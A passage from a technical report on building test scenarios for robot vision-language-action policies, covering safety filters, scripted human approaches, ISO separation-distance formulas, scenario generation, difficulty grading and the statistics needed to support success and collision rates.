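| Position fixed at the start | 17.8 | 23.9 | 70.8 | 63.1 | 55.6 | 25.5 |
| KNOWS | 23.6 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |

With still obstacles, the fixed-position filter did slightly better than KNOWS, as expected given its exact information. Once the obstacle moved, the fixed-position filter was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS did about as well as before. In the first row, π0.5 on its own collided with the moving obstacle in about three-quarters of episodes, although Park and colleagues had chosen a speed slow enough for the arm to get out of the way.

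Cui and colleagues propose a filter that corrects a whole action chunk at once, which makes the movement smoother. It allows the robot to break the distance rule, but with a penalty. In the one real-robot example they report, π0 knocked over a bottle without the filter and went around it with the filter. If a person moved during a chunk, the filter would need a prediction of that movement or could not respond until the next chunk.

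### From moving objects to people

All these filter tests used household objects as obstacles. A person, unlike those objects, may arrive after the episode begins. KNOWS finds the objects and fits an ellipsoid to each one at the start, then updates only their positions. A hand that appeared three seconds later would have no ellipsoid unless the software also checked for new objects. KNOWS also uses an object detector that was fine-tuned on things a robot can pick up.

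Even if the detector found the person, the ellipsoid would keep its original shape while the person stretched out an arm. KNOWS also assumes an object stays at its last known position when the robot's arm hides it from the camera. That is reasonable for a carton, which usually stays still, but a hand could move much closer while hidden. Like AEGIS, KNOWS checks only the gripper, so a person who leaned in from the side could still collide with the robot's elbow.

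Handovers raise a different problem. KNOWS removes the target from its list of obstacles, since the robot could never grasp a bowl it had to avoid. If the instruction is to feed a person or put something in their hand, the person is the target, so the filter would stop protecting them just as the gripper came close, unless it had a separate rule for gentle contact.

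## How do you build a group of human approach scenarios?

A group of approach scenarios has to control timing as well as geometry, because a person arrives partway through an episode and keeps moving, while a moved camera or an unfamiliar tool stays the same throughout. If a hand crosses the table one second later, it may miss the gripper, and an experimenter could mistake lucky timing for a safe response by the robot.

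### The factors of an approach path

| Factor | How to specify it |
|---|---|
| Entry direction | Angle around the table, measured from a stated zero |
| Height | Distance of the hand above the table |
| Speed | Metres per second, and whether it changes on the way |
| Moment of entry | Phase of the task, such as "while the gripper carries the bowl" |
| End point | Where the movement stops |
| What follows | The person stays, withdraws after a pause, or passes straight through |
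| Visibility | For each camera, the first moment at which the person appears |

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that when an operator enters and how fast they move both vary in practice. Tying the entry to an event is better than tying it to a fixed time, because policies work at different speeds. A hand that enters three seconds into the episode might meet one robot as it reaches for the bowl and another as it carries the bowl away.

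The experimenter has to measure visibility rather than set it, because it is determined by the other factors and the camera positions. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, did this for moving objects by recording at every step whether each camera could see the object. This matters because a hand that comes from behind the robot may stay hidden by the arm until it is very close. If a policy fails more often on that side, the reason may simply be that the cameras saw the hand later.

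### When is an approach unexpected?

An approach can be unexpected because it differs from the training data or because the cameras see it late. These are separate properties, so each needs its own measure.

For the first, let $h(t)$ be the position of the person's hand at time $t$ after entry, measured from the robot's base, and let $G$ be the set of hand paths in the training demonstrations. The distance from the test path to the nearest training path is

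$$D(h) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_t\, \lVert h(t) - g(t) \rVert.$$

If $D$ is 40 cm, even the most similar training path is 40 cm away from the test path at some moment. The measure covers direction, height and speed together, but you have to compare the task phase separately.

Most fine-tuning data contains no people, so $G$ is empty and every path is equally unfamiliar. If the policy does better with some directions than others, the reason must be something other than familiarity, such as visibility. Even to a model fine-tuned on Cui and colleagues' moving-hand data, an entry partway through an episode is apparently new from any direction. To isolate the effect of direction, an experimenter would have to record demonstrations in which hands enter from some sides and keep the other sides for testing.

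For late appearance, the natural measure is the warning time,

$$W = t_{\text{contact}} - t_{\text{visible}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{visible}}$ is the moment when the person first covers a stated number of pixels in an image from a camera the policy uses, and $t_{\text{contact}}$ is the moment when the robot would touch the person if it didn't respond. An approach is late if $W$ is shorter than the time the robot needs to take an image, compute a response and stop. The same path can therefore be late for one model and early for a faster one.

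### A capsule, a hand or a whole body

The simplest human proxy is a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It takes little compute to simulate, and the software can calculate its distance from the robot exactly. But it doesn't look like a person, so a policy that ignores a capsule might still respond to an arm in a sleeve.

Cui and colleagues used more realistic hands. They combined MANO, an adjustable model of the human hand, with GrabNet, a program that generates plausible grasps, to produce 462 hand-object pairs. Each pair moves as one unit, so the fingers don't open or close during the approach. The hand model also leaves out the forearm, elbow and shoulder that follow a real hand into the workspace.

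A full animated body includes the shoulders and torso as well as the hand. For their collision clips, Wang and colleagues used SMPL-X, a whole-body model, with three appearances. Their simulator, Habitat 3.0, reports contact between the robot and the person, so it would record a lean that brings a shoulder into the robot's elbow. But a full body has many more details to specify. The same hand path could go with a dozen torso postures, each of which would hide a different part of the scene.

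For a robot on a table, modeling the person as an arm from the shoulder down is a reasonable compromise. The simulator can draw the arm realistically for the cameras and use a few capsules inside it to calculate distance and contact. Repeating some paths with only the capsules visible would show whether the realistic surface changes the robot's behavior.

### Scripting the movement

Cui and colleagues describe each LIBERO-Safety task in a text file, which has a block for moving objects. The block allows two kinds of motion:

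- **Linear:** the designer gives a direction, a travel distance $d$, a period $T$ and a height offset. The object slides to a point $d$ away and back again once per period, so its speed is $2d/T$.
- **Circular:** the designer gives a centre, a period, a time step and a starting orientation. The object's initial distance from the centre sets the radius.

Neither kind has a setting for a start time, a pause or a stop. A designer can still imitate an entry by starting the hand outside the cameras' view, but the hand will come back every period. With a travel distance of 1 m and a period of 5 seconds, the hand moves at 0.4 m/s. If the cameras cover only the last 60 cm of its path, it comes into view after 1 second, turns round after 2.5 seconds and disappears after 4 seconds.

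Park and colleagues use moving obstacles that are closer to a human reach. The obstacles travel between two waypoints in 30 control steps and then stop. They never withdraw, so the experiment can't show whether a robot that had stopped would continue once the way was clear.

Agarwal compared six conditions: an object that stays still, one that circles with a radius of 2.5 cm, one that shuttles over 30 cm, and three that move 5, 15 or 30 cm one way and stop. Without a safety filter, π0.5 disturbed the stationary object in 83.5% of episodes, but disturbed the object that moved 30 cm one way in only 46.0%. Presumably that object had often left the robot's path before the arm arrived. A useful approach path therefore has to bring the person to where the robot is about to be, since motion alone doesn't make a scenario harder.

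Agarwal's objects moved at 5 cm per second. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, which is 32 times as fast.

The most important thing scripted motion leaves out is people's reactions to the robot. Somebody who sees the gripper coming may pull back, wait for it to pass or hurry across in front of it. A scripted hand keeps going, so it will often cause collisions that a real person would have prevented. A fixed script would also miss collisions that reactions might cause, such as when a robot swerves left just as a person steps left, as two people do in a corridor.

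An experimenter could give the proxy hand a simple rule, such as stopping for a second whenever the gripper comes within 20 cm. But the hand's path would then depend on what the robot does, so two policies would no longer face the same path. It seems best to use fixed scripts to find the cause of a failure, and to run separate tests with a proxy that reacts.

### How much distance does the robot need?

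Engineers who build collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, already have a formula for this. One of their methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets the minimum distance between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives this protective separation distance as

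$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ is how far a part of the body can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

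If the person's speed isn't measured, the calculation of separation distance uses 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The robot in *Safe physical HRI* took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's movement alone adds 1.6 × 0.53 ≈ 0.85 m to that distance.

According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the requirements for collaborative applications from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe the integration as partial and report that the revised first part excludes household products and service robots that interact with the public. So for a kitchen robot, the formula is a useful yardstick but not a requirement of that standard.

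The formula shows how much a VLA policy's slowness matters. In Agarwal's experiments, π0.5 produced ten actions per call, and the robot carried them out at 20 per second, which takes 0.5 seconds. The policy uses no new image during that time, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. The next call to the model took 343 milliseconds on a laptop processor, in which the person walks another 0.55 m, for a total of 1.35 m.

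The delay is longest if the person appears just after the policy has taken an image. The call that uses the old image then has to finish before the ten actions begin, which adds another 343 milliseconds. The robot can first respond to the person after 1.19 seconds, when the person has covered 1.9 m. This assumes that the robot waits during each call. Agarwal shortened the call to 177 milliseconds by trimming the model's input and halving the number of flow-matching steps, which would reduce the worst case to 0.85 seconds and 1.4 m.

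The next table puts these delays into the formula as an illustration, not a safety calculation. The arm moves towards the person at 0.25 m/s and can brake to a halt in 0.1 seconds, and the last three terms of the formula add up to 5 cm.

| Term | Separate sensor, reacts in 0.1 s | Policy, reacts in 1.19 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, $S_h$ | 0.32 m | 2.06 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, $S_r$ | 0.03 m | 0.13 m |
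| Robot's braking distance, $S_s$ | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| **Total** | **0.41 m** | **2.25 m** |

(In the second column, the robot stands still while the model computes and moves only during the ten actions.) Such a policy would have to notice a person more than two metres away, well before they reached the table. For comparison, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.24 m for a robot that moves at 5 m/s but reacts in 4 milliseconds. That figure leaves out the allowances for intrusion and for errors in the person's position.

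Industrial safety normally rests on separate sensors, rated for how reliably they work, and not on the program that carries out the task. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when something crosses it. Another standard, ISO 13855, determines how far from the robot the curtain must stand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives its formula as

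$$S = K\,T + C, \qquad C = 8(d - 14)\ \text{mm}.$$

$K$ is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm, $T$ is the total time the system needs to stop the robot, and $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects. If $d$ is 30, the curtain has to stand an extra 12.8 cm away, because part of a hand could pass through before the curtain reacts.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the times in these formulas have to include the software's worst-case running time and the sensor's update rate, so they can't be averages. A good score in an approach group therefore can't replace a rated stopping system, but it shows how often the robot would have to rely on one.

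A simulated test can easily leave out the policy's delay. LIBERO's simulation advances only when it receives an action, so a scripted person normally stands still while the model computes. To account for a 343-millisecond model call, the experimenter has to add about seven control steps during which the robot holds its position and the person keeps moving. Without these steps, the test omits more than half of the worst-case delay.

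### What to measure

The collision rate leaves out most of what happens in an approach. A robot that stopped 30 cm from the hand and one that brushed past it at full speed would both count as collision-free.

**Minimum separation** is the smallest distance between any part of the robot and any part of the person during the episode. It has to include the robot's forearm and elbow, not just the gripper. The experimenter should also record the robot's speed at that moment, because a five-centimetre gap is harmless if the arm is stationary but not if it is moving fast.

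**Reaction time** is the time from the person's first appearance to the robot's first change of motion. A robot at work changes its motion constantly, so the change has to be measured against a second run from the same starting state, with the same random seed, in which the person is missing from the policy's images. If $x_{\text{seen}}(t)$ and $x_{\text{unseen}}(t)$ are the gripper's positions in the two runs, the reaction time is

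$$t_{\text{react}} = \min\{\,t : \lVert x_{\text{seen}}(t) - x_{\text{unseen}}(t)\rVert > \varepsilon\,\} - t_{\text{visible}}.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ should be larger than the differences between repeated runs without a person. The formula detects any change, including movement towards the hand, so it is worth recording whether the robot slowed down, turned away or sped up.

**Contact** should be measured from the physics engine's contact record. SafeLIBERO instead counts a collision when the obstacle has moved more than 1 mm, which can happen without the robot touching it. Agarwal recorded both measures. Of the episodes that the 1 mm rule counted as collisions, 82% included contact with the robot when π0.5 ran without a filter, but only 48% did with Agarwal's filter.

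**Contact force** is harder to simulate well. LIBERO-Safety records the largest force on each side of the gripper, but a test with people should record force on every link of the arm. If the script sets the position of the simulated person's hand at each step, the hand can't give way as a real one would, and the simulated force will probably be too high. That force can still be used to compare policies, but not to estimate injuries.

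**Resumption** measures whether the robot finishes its task after the person leaves, and how much longer it takes than it would with no one present. Without it, a policy that stops permanently when a hand first appears would look perfectly safe.

### One complete group

Suppose a robot arm fixed to a table has to put a bowl on a plate. In each scenario, a human arm reaches in 15 cm above the table, stops for one second where it meets the gripper's path, and withdraws the way it came. Combining eight entry directions, two speeds and three task phases gives 48 scenarios, each run from the same 50 starting states.

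The approach directions are 45 degrees apart, starting 22.5 degrees from the line through the robot's base, so no path runs straight through the base. The three phases are reaching for the bowl, carrying it and lowering it onto the plate.

The timing needs the most care. The experimenter first runs the policy with nobody there, records where the gripper is at each step, and excludes starting states from which the policy fails. The experimenter then scripts the human arm to meet the gripper halfway through the chosen phase, while the gripper is moving. Until the arm appears in an image, the policy receives the same input as before and repeats the recorded movement, so the arm and gripper will collide unless the policy responds.

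The robot fails an episode if it touches the person while moving faster than a set threshold, such as 1 cm per second. A hand bumping into a robot arm that has already stopped doesn't count as a failure, because separation monitoring only requires the robot to stop in time. To score a safe success, the robot must also finish the task after the person withdraws.

Four controls accompany the 48 scenarios:

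| Control | Difference from the test | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No person | The workspace stays clear | The effect of the whole approach on a task the policy can otherwise do |
| Person outside | The human arm moves at the same speed but stays out of the robot's reach | Making way for a person, as opposed to reacting to the sight of one |
| Moving box | A box of the same size follows the same path | The effect of human appearance |
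| Invisible person | The simulator leaves the arm out of the policy's images but keeps it solid | The effect of seeing the person at all |

Suppose the robot hits the invisible arm in 49 of 50 episodes and the visible arm in 12. The only difference is whether the policy could see the arm, so seeing it prevented about 37 collisions. If the robot hits the box in 13 episodes, the policy probably responds to moving obstacles in general. If it hits the box in 45, the policy is responding to something specific to the human arm.

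A policy that stops whenever a person is in view would also rarely hit the visible arm. The scenario with a person outside the workspace can identify such a policy, because the robot would stop there too and fail to finish a task nobody was obstructing.

Approach directions can differ in how much warning the cameras give. A hand coming from the front might become visible 60 cm from contact, but a hand coming from behind the robot only at 30 cm. To separate the effect of direction from that of warning time, the experimenter can repeat the front approaches and leave the hand out of the images until it is 30 cm away. If the front and rear results then match, late appearance explains the original difference. A hand that suddenly appears is unnatural, so a screen at the edge of the table would be better if it can hide the hand without hiding anything else.

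### Could any controller have avoided contact?

Before testing the policy, the experimenter should check that contact is avoidable on every path. A controller simpler than the motion planner of Cui and colleagues is enough, because the robot only has to stop. It follows the movement recorded without a person and slows down as the person comes closer. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the protective separation distance into a speed limit:

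$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - a T_r - v_h.$$

$S$ is the current distance between the robot and the person, $v_h$ the person's speed towards the robot, $T_r$ the robot's reaction time, $a$ its braking deceleration, and $C$ an allowance for errors in perception. If the result is zero or less, the robot has to stand still.

Suppose the two hand speeds in the group are 0.3 and 1.6 m/s. With the 0.1-second reaction time and the braking from the earlier illustration, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s has to start slowing down when the slow hand is 15 cm away or the fast one is 41 cm away, and has to be at rest by the time they are 8 cm and 21 cm away, respectively. If the controller still lets the moving arm touch the person, or can't finish the task afterwards, the scenario needs to be changed before it can count against a policy. More elaborate controllers calculate every position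 that the robot and the person could reach in the time available. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, robots with such controllers can keep working with a person about 20 cm away, as long as sensors track the person continuously.

This controller knows the person's position at every moment, which the policy does not. A second check should therefore give the controller new positions only when the policy would take an image, and delay its response by the length of a model call. For a hand that becomes visible 60 cm before contact, the results depend on speed:

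- **At 0.3 m/s**, the warning time is 2 seconds. The policy needs at most 1.19 seconds to respond and 0.1 to brake, so it has enough time.
- **At 1.6 m/s**, the warning time is 0.375 seconds. Even if the policy takes an image at the ideal moment, the call and the braking take 0.44 seconds, so it can't stop in time.

If a slow hand becomes visible only 30 cm before contact, the policy has 1 second of warning, and the outcome depends on when it happens to take its next image.

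A collision with the fast hand therefore shows that this robot needs a separate sensor or a much shorter delay. It is not evidence that the policy failed to recognise a person. The fast scenarios can still be used to check the simulation, because the robot should hit the visible and invisible arms about equally often. If it avoids the visible arm much more often, the simulator is probably pausing the person's movement while the model computes.

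## How do you combine, grade and count the scenarios?

The camera, tool and approach groups total 4,000 episodes, not counting the approach group's extra controls. That is too many scenes to set up by hand, so the experimenter has to write scenarios in a form that a program can generate. The experimenter also has to choose which changes to combine, how to grade scenarios by difficulty, and how many episodes to run to support a conclusion.

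### Writing scenarios that a program can generate

LIBERO describes its tasks in the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL), which comes from BEHAVIOR, an earlier benchmark of simulated household activities. A BDDL file lists the objects, the starting conditions and the conditions for success. Each condition is a short statement such as On(bowl, table). The file doesn't prescribe any steps, so any movements that lead to the success conditions count.

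Standard BDDL has no entries for the camera, the lighting or forbidden contacts. For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues therefore had to make their changes in several places. They added extra objects in the BDDL file, changed lights and textures in separate scene files, and moved the camera and the arm's joints through program code. Cui and colleagues put all of this into one extended file format, UBDDL, in which a task has four parts:

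- the goal conditions
- the safety constraints, which the simulator checks at every time step, and which can forbid contact between two named things or limit the gripper's force
- the distributions from which the simulator draws the starting positions, together with the paths of any moving objects
- the environment parameters, which are the camera's position and orientation, the scene's appearance and the image noise

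A simplified file for a bowl task with a turned camera and a moving hand might contain these lines:

```
(:goal (And (On bowl_1 plate_1)))
(:cam_view (:horizon 30) (:vertical 0))
(:dynamics (hand_1 (:motion_type linear)
                   (:motion_travel_dist 1.0)
                   (:motion_period 5)))
(:constraint (And (CheckRobotContact hand_1)))
```

This format makes control conditions easy to produce and check. Changing 30 to 0 creates the camera control, and a text comparison of the two files confirms that nothing else differs.

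Some factors still need work outside the file. UBDDL specifies the arm's starting pose by its number in a list of 500, and pose 255 isn't necessarily further from the usual pose than pose 12, so the experimenter should record the actual joint angles. Cui and colleagues describe no block that sets the length of a hook, so each hook has to be a separate object with its own mesh, which the generating program must create before it writes the scenario.

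### Grids, random sampling and fuzzing

A grid tests every combination of the listed values. This makes causes of failure easy to find, since every scenario has neighbours that differ in only one factor, but the number of scenarios grows quickly. Crossing seven camera angles with 20 hooks and 48 approach paths gives 6,720 scenarios, or 336,000 episodes if each scenario is run from 50 starting states. At 20 seconds per episode, one machine would need about 78 days to run them one after another. Testing the three groups separately would take less than a day.

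Random sampling draws a value for every factor at once, so the experimenter can stop at any number of scenarios. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, used it for fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find those that cause failures. Their generator varies ten things:

- the type, position and orientation of the target objects
- the number, type, position and orientation of the distractors
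- the brightness of the light
- the position and orientation of the camera

It picks target objects at random and rejects any pair that appears on a hand-made list of impossible tasks, such as balancing an apple on a ball. It then places the objects at least 15 cm apart, adds distractors if needed, and changes the light or the camera.

VLATest used this generator to produce 18,604 scenes for four simple tasks and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were weak even in ordinary scenes. On average, they picked up the right object in 12.8% of episodes and put one object into another in 0.5%.

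| Change | Result, across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 5° per axis and moved by up to 5 cm | 34.0% of previously successful scenes still succeeded |
| Light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer | 61.3% of previously successful scenes still succeeded |
| Four distractors instead of none | Success at picking up fell from 17.3% to 8.3% |
| Objects absent from the training data | Success at picking up fell from 12.8% to 3.3% |
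| Reworded instruction | Success at picking up fell by about a third |

The camera and lighting figures have a weakness that other tests could easily share. Wang and colleagues re-ran only the scenes in which a model had already succeeded, and they report no re-runs without a change. If a policy's movements vary randomly, some of its successes will not recur even in an identical scene. For example, a policy with a 30% chance of success in each of 1,000 scenes will succeed in about 300. If the experimenter repeats those 300 unchanged, it will succeed in only about 90.

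This may have happened with Octo, a model that generates its movements from random noise. When the task was to move one object near another, the two versions of Octo kept 4 of their 21 successes under changed lighting, while the other five models kept 399 of 402. VLATest attributes Octo's losses to its narrower training images, but repeating the tests with the original lighting could have produced much of the same drop.

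Random sampling also leaves gaps. In VLATest, the target positions covered about 9% of the table with 10 scenes, 64% with 100 and all of it with 1,000. Placing objects at random over 100 equal cells would give almost exactly the same coverage, whereas a grid could cover all the cells with 100 scenes. If a second factor also had 100 possible values, 1,000 random scenes would include fewer than a tenth of the 10,000 combinations. Full coverage of the table therefore isn't evidence that the scenes cover combinations of factors.

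Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may not be the most efficient way to find failures, and they suggest search methods instead. Red-teaming studies have since applied such methods to VLA models. A grid is still the best choice for finding the cause of a failure.

### What makes a scenario hard?

One way to grade difficulty is by the size of the change. For moved cameras, a 10-degree change could be Level 1 and a 20-degree change Level 2. Anyone can reproduce such levels, and they stay the same when better models appear. LIBERO-X grades difficulty similarly, but each level adds a new kind of change. It also labels each task by properties such as the number of steps, which shows where failures within a level occur. Nearly all models' success rates fell almost to zero on tasks with three or more steps.

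Grading by size has two drawbacks. A larger change isn't always harder, and there is no obvious common scale for 20 degrees of camera movement and 4 cm of hook length. The predicted miss can put these two factors on the same scale. A 15-degree camera orbit gives a predicted miss of 5.2 cm for an object 20 cm from the centre, and a hook 4 cm longer gives one of 4 cm. For a person's approach, warning time is a better measure of size.

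The other way to grade a scenario is to count how many reference models fail it. Fei and colleagues graded LIBERO-Plus this way, using OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-Fast and UniVLA. All four models succeed at Level 1, and one fewer succeeds at each level after that.

Defining the levels by the success of four reference models is circular if the same results then serve as evidence about the levels. By definition, the models' average success is 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% across the five levels. It would fall this way even if the changes had nothing to do with difficulty. Fei and colleagues nevertheless plot success against level and describe the curves as showing performance as the intensity of the change increases.

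Luck alone can create such levels. Suppose all tasks are equally hard, and each of the four models has an independent 60% chance of success on every one. About 13% of the tasks would still fall in Level 1, 35% in Level 2, 35% in Level 3, 15% in Level 4 and 3% in Level 5. A fifth model with the same ability would score about 60% at every level. The experimenter can check whether the levels reflect real difficulty by testing models that were not used in the grading, or by rerunning the reference models with new random seeds.

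The levels also depend on the weaknesses of the reference models. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the camera tasks in LIBERO-Plus, so at most 1.8% of them can be in Level 1, however slightly the camera moved. If a different model had been used instead of UniVLA, many of these tasks would probably be in an easier level. LIBERO-X (Wang et al.) makes a related criticism, that grading by several models' results can introduce bias and is hard to interpret.

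Reference models are still useful for removing scenarios that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between policies. It makes sense to define the levels by size first, then run the reference models and report their failure rates as a finding.

### When two things change at once

A robot may face a moved camera and an unfamiliar tool at the same time. To find out whether two changes together hurt performance more than expected from their separate effects, the experimenter needs to test four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both.

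Fei and colleagues measure this with what they call the compositionality gap. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Imagine running all four conditions equally often and keeping only the successful episodes. The share of these that had both changes is

$$p_{11} = \frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}}.$$

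If $p_A$ is the share that had the first change, with or without the second, and $p_B$ the share that had the second, the gap is the covariance

$$\Delta = p_{11} - p_A\,p_B.$$

Suppose the success rates are 0.95 with neither change, 0.60 and 0.40 with one each, and 0.15 with both. They add up to 2.10, so

$$p_{11} = \frac{0.15}{2.10} \approx 0.071, \qquad p_A = \frac{0.75}{2.10} \approx 0.357, \qquad p_B = \frac{0.55}{2.10} \approx 0.262,$$

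and $\Delta \approx 0.071 - 0.094 \approx -0.022$. The negative sign means that the combination does more damage than expected.

"Expected" has a precise meaning here. Some algebra shows that the gap is zero when

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{0.95} \approx 0.25.$$

In other words, each change should remove the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Separately, the changes lower success by 35 and 55 points, so if one instead expected the losses to add up, only 5% success would remain and the measured 15% would be better than expected. Reporting the measured joint rate beside the expected one is therefore clearer than reporting $\Delta$ alone.

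Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six factors, with 2,000 episodes per condition. The table shows four of the pairs, in percent. The expected rates come from the formula above, using the model's usual 97.1% as the rate without changes.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both, expected | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background, moved camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
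| New background, image noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Moved camera, new starting pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| New layout, changed lighting | 71.8 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 57.2 |

The measured joint rate is below the expected rate for all 15 pairs. This is surprising because some starting states are harder than others. If the same hard states failed under both changes, the failures would overlap and the joint rate would be higher than expected.

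Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to entangled representations inside the model. A simpler possibility is that the errors add up. If each change makes the hand miss by 1 cm and the gripper tolerates 1.5 cm, either change alone is harmless, but both together can cause a failure. The success rates fit both explanations, and recording where the hand closes would help decide between them.

Among the three shifts in this report, some combinations deserve a test because one change alters the effect of the other:

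- **Moved camera and person:** a person may be visible only from the moved camera, or only from the original one. The same approach path then gives the policy a different warning time. A policy that misreads positions from the new viewpoint might also dodge towards the person.
- **Moved camera and unfamiliar tool:** the two errors can add up or cancel out. A miss of 5.2 cm from the camera and 4 cm from the hook can give anything from 1.2 to 9.2 cm, depending on their directions, so the group should turn the camera both ways.
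- **Unfamiliar tool and person:** a longer tool reaches further, so a path that safely clears the gripper may cross the tool's tip. A safety filter that checks only the gripper would miss this contact.

The changes should be moderate. If the moved camera alone reduces success to 2%, a second change can lower it by at most 2 percentage points.

### Success, collisions and partial progress

An episode that involves a person or an obstacle has four possible outcomes, because the robot may or may not finish the task and may or may not touch something forbidden. A single success rate merges some of them. Suppose that a policy produces these results in 100 episodes when the simulator lets every episode run to the end:

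| | No forbidden contact | Forbidden contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | 40 | 20 |
| **Task not completed** | 30 | 10 |

Suppose a policy has a success rate of 60%, a collision rate of 30% and a safe-success rate (success without a collision) of 40%. If the simulator ended each episode at the first contact, the success rate would fall to 40%, even though the policy and its collision rate hadn't changed. LIBERO-Safety ends the episode at first contact and SafeLIBERO doesn't, so their success rates are not comparable.

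Ending the episode at the first violation also hides what would have happened next. A light touch looks the same as the start of a hard push, and the test can't show whether the robot would have withdrawn. If the first violation is too much gripper force, the collision rate omits any collision that would have followed. A simulated test can record the first contact and continue, so the experimenter can later calculate results both as if the episode had ended there and for the full run.

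Success can stay almost constant while safety gets worse. When Cui and colleagues changed the layout of tabletop scenes, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. Collisions were rare in both conditions, so the increase could be partly due to chance, but the success rate alone doesn't show it. They also observed robots that avoided every obstacle and then picked up the wrong object, a failure that neither rate identifies.

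Recording partial progress helps to locate such failures. In VLATest, moving one object near another consists of grasping the right object, moving it, and leaving it close enough to the other one. The seven models reached these stages in 25.0%, 13.7% and 6.0% of episodes on average. Wang and colleagues divide each rate by the one before it and call the result the transfer rate:

$$Tr_n = \frac{\text{success rate at stage } n}{\text{success rate at stage } n-1}.$$

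Here it is 25% for the grasp, 55% for the movement and 44% for the final placement. With unfamiliar objects, the only statistically significant drops were at the grasp, in two of the four tasks. VLATest concludes that the models often fail to recognise the objects. However, a robot that recognises an object but can't grip its unfamiliar shape would also fail at the grasp. Recording whether the hand came near the right object would distinguish the two causes.

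Progress at an early stage doesn't guarantee more completed tasks. When VLATest split the instruction for putting one object inside another into two steps, the share of episodes in which the models moved the right object rose from 0.6% to 6.2%, but the share in which they completed the task fell from 0.5% to 0.1%.

### How many episodes are enough?

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of episodes, the range is

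$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Unlike simpler formulas, it works reasonably well when successes are rare.

In the A²-VLA experiment of Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 150 episodes with source tools and 7 of 150 with unseen ones. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are 16% to 29% and 2% to 9%. If the episodes are independent, the drop is much too large to be chance.

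They are not fully independent, because each episode used a tool drawn at random from a small set. The 150 episodes with unseen tools shared 25 tools, about six episodes per tool. If one hook is hopeless, all its episodes fail together, and six failures reveal little more than one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of episodes by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of episodes per tool and $\rho$ measures how similar the results with the same tool are, from 0 to 1. With $m = 6$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, 150 episodes are worth about 60. The intervals widen to 13% to 34% and 2% to 13%, so they now just about touch. More tools with fewer episodes each would have given a more precise answer for the same effort.

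Repeating the same starting states can mislead in a similar way. Cui and colleagues ran 50 episodes with each of three random seeds, always from recorded starting states. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 68.0% of the ordinary interaction tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.0 across the seeds, whereas independent sets of 50 episodes should give a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. The three runs were apparently near-copies of one another, so the 150 episodes contain little more information than 50. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate should therefore be about 54% to 79%, rather than the 60% to 75% that 150 independent episodes would give.

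Safety claims need an especially large number of episodes. A robot that touches nobody in 50 independent episodes could still have a true collision rate of 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the experimenter needs 299 independent episodes without a collision.

When planning a comparison, the experimenter has to decide how small a difference the test should detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates in two conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

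$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

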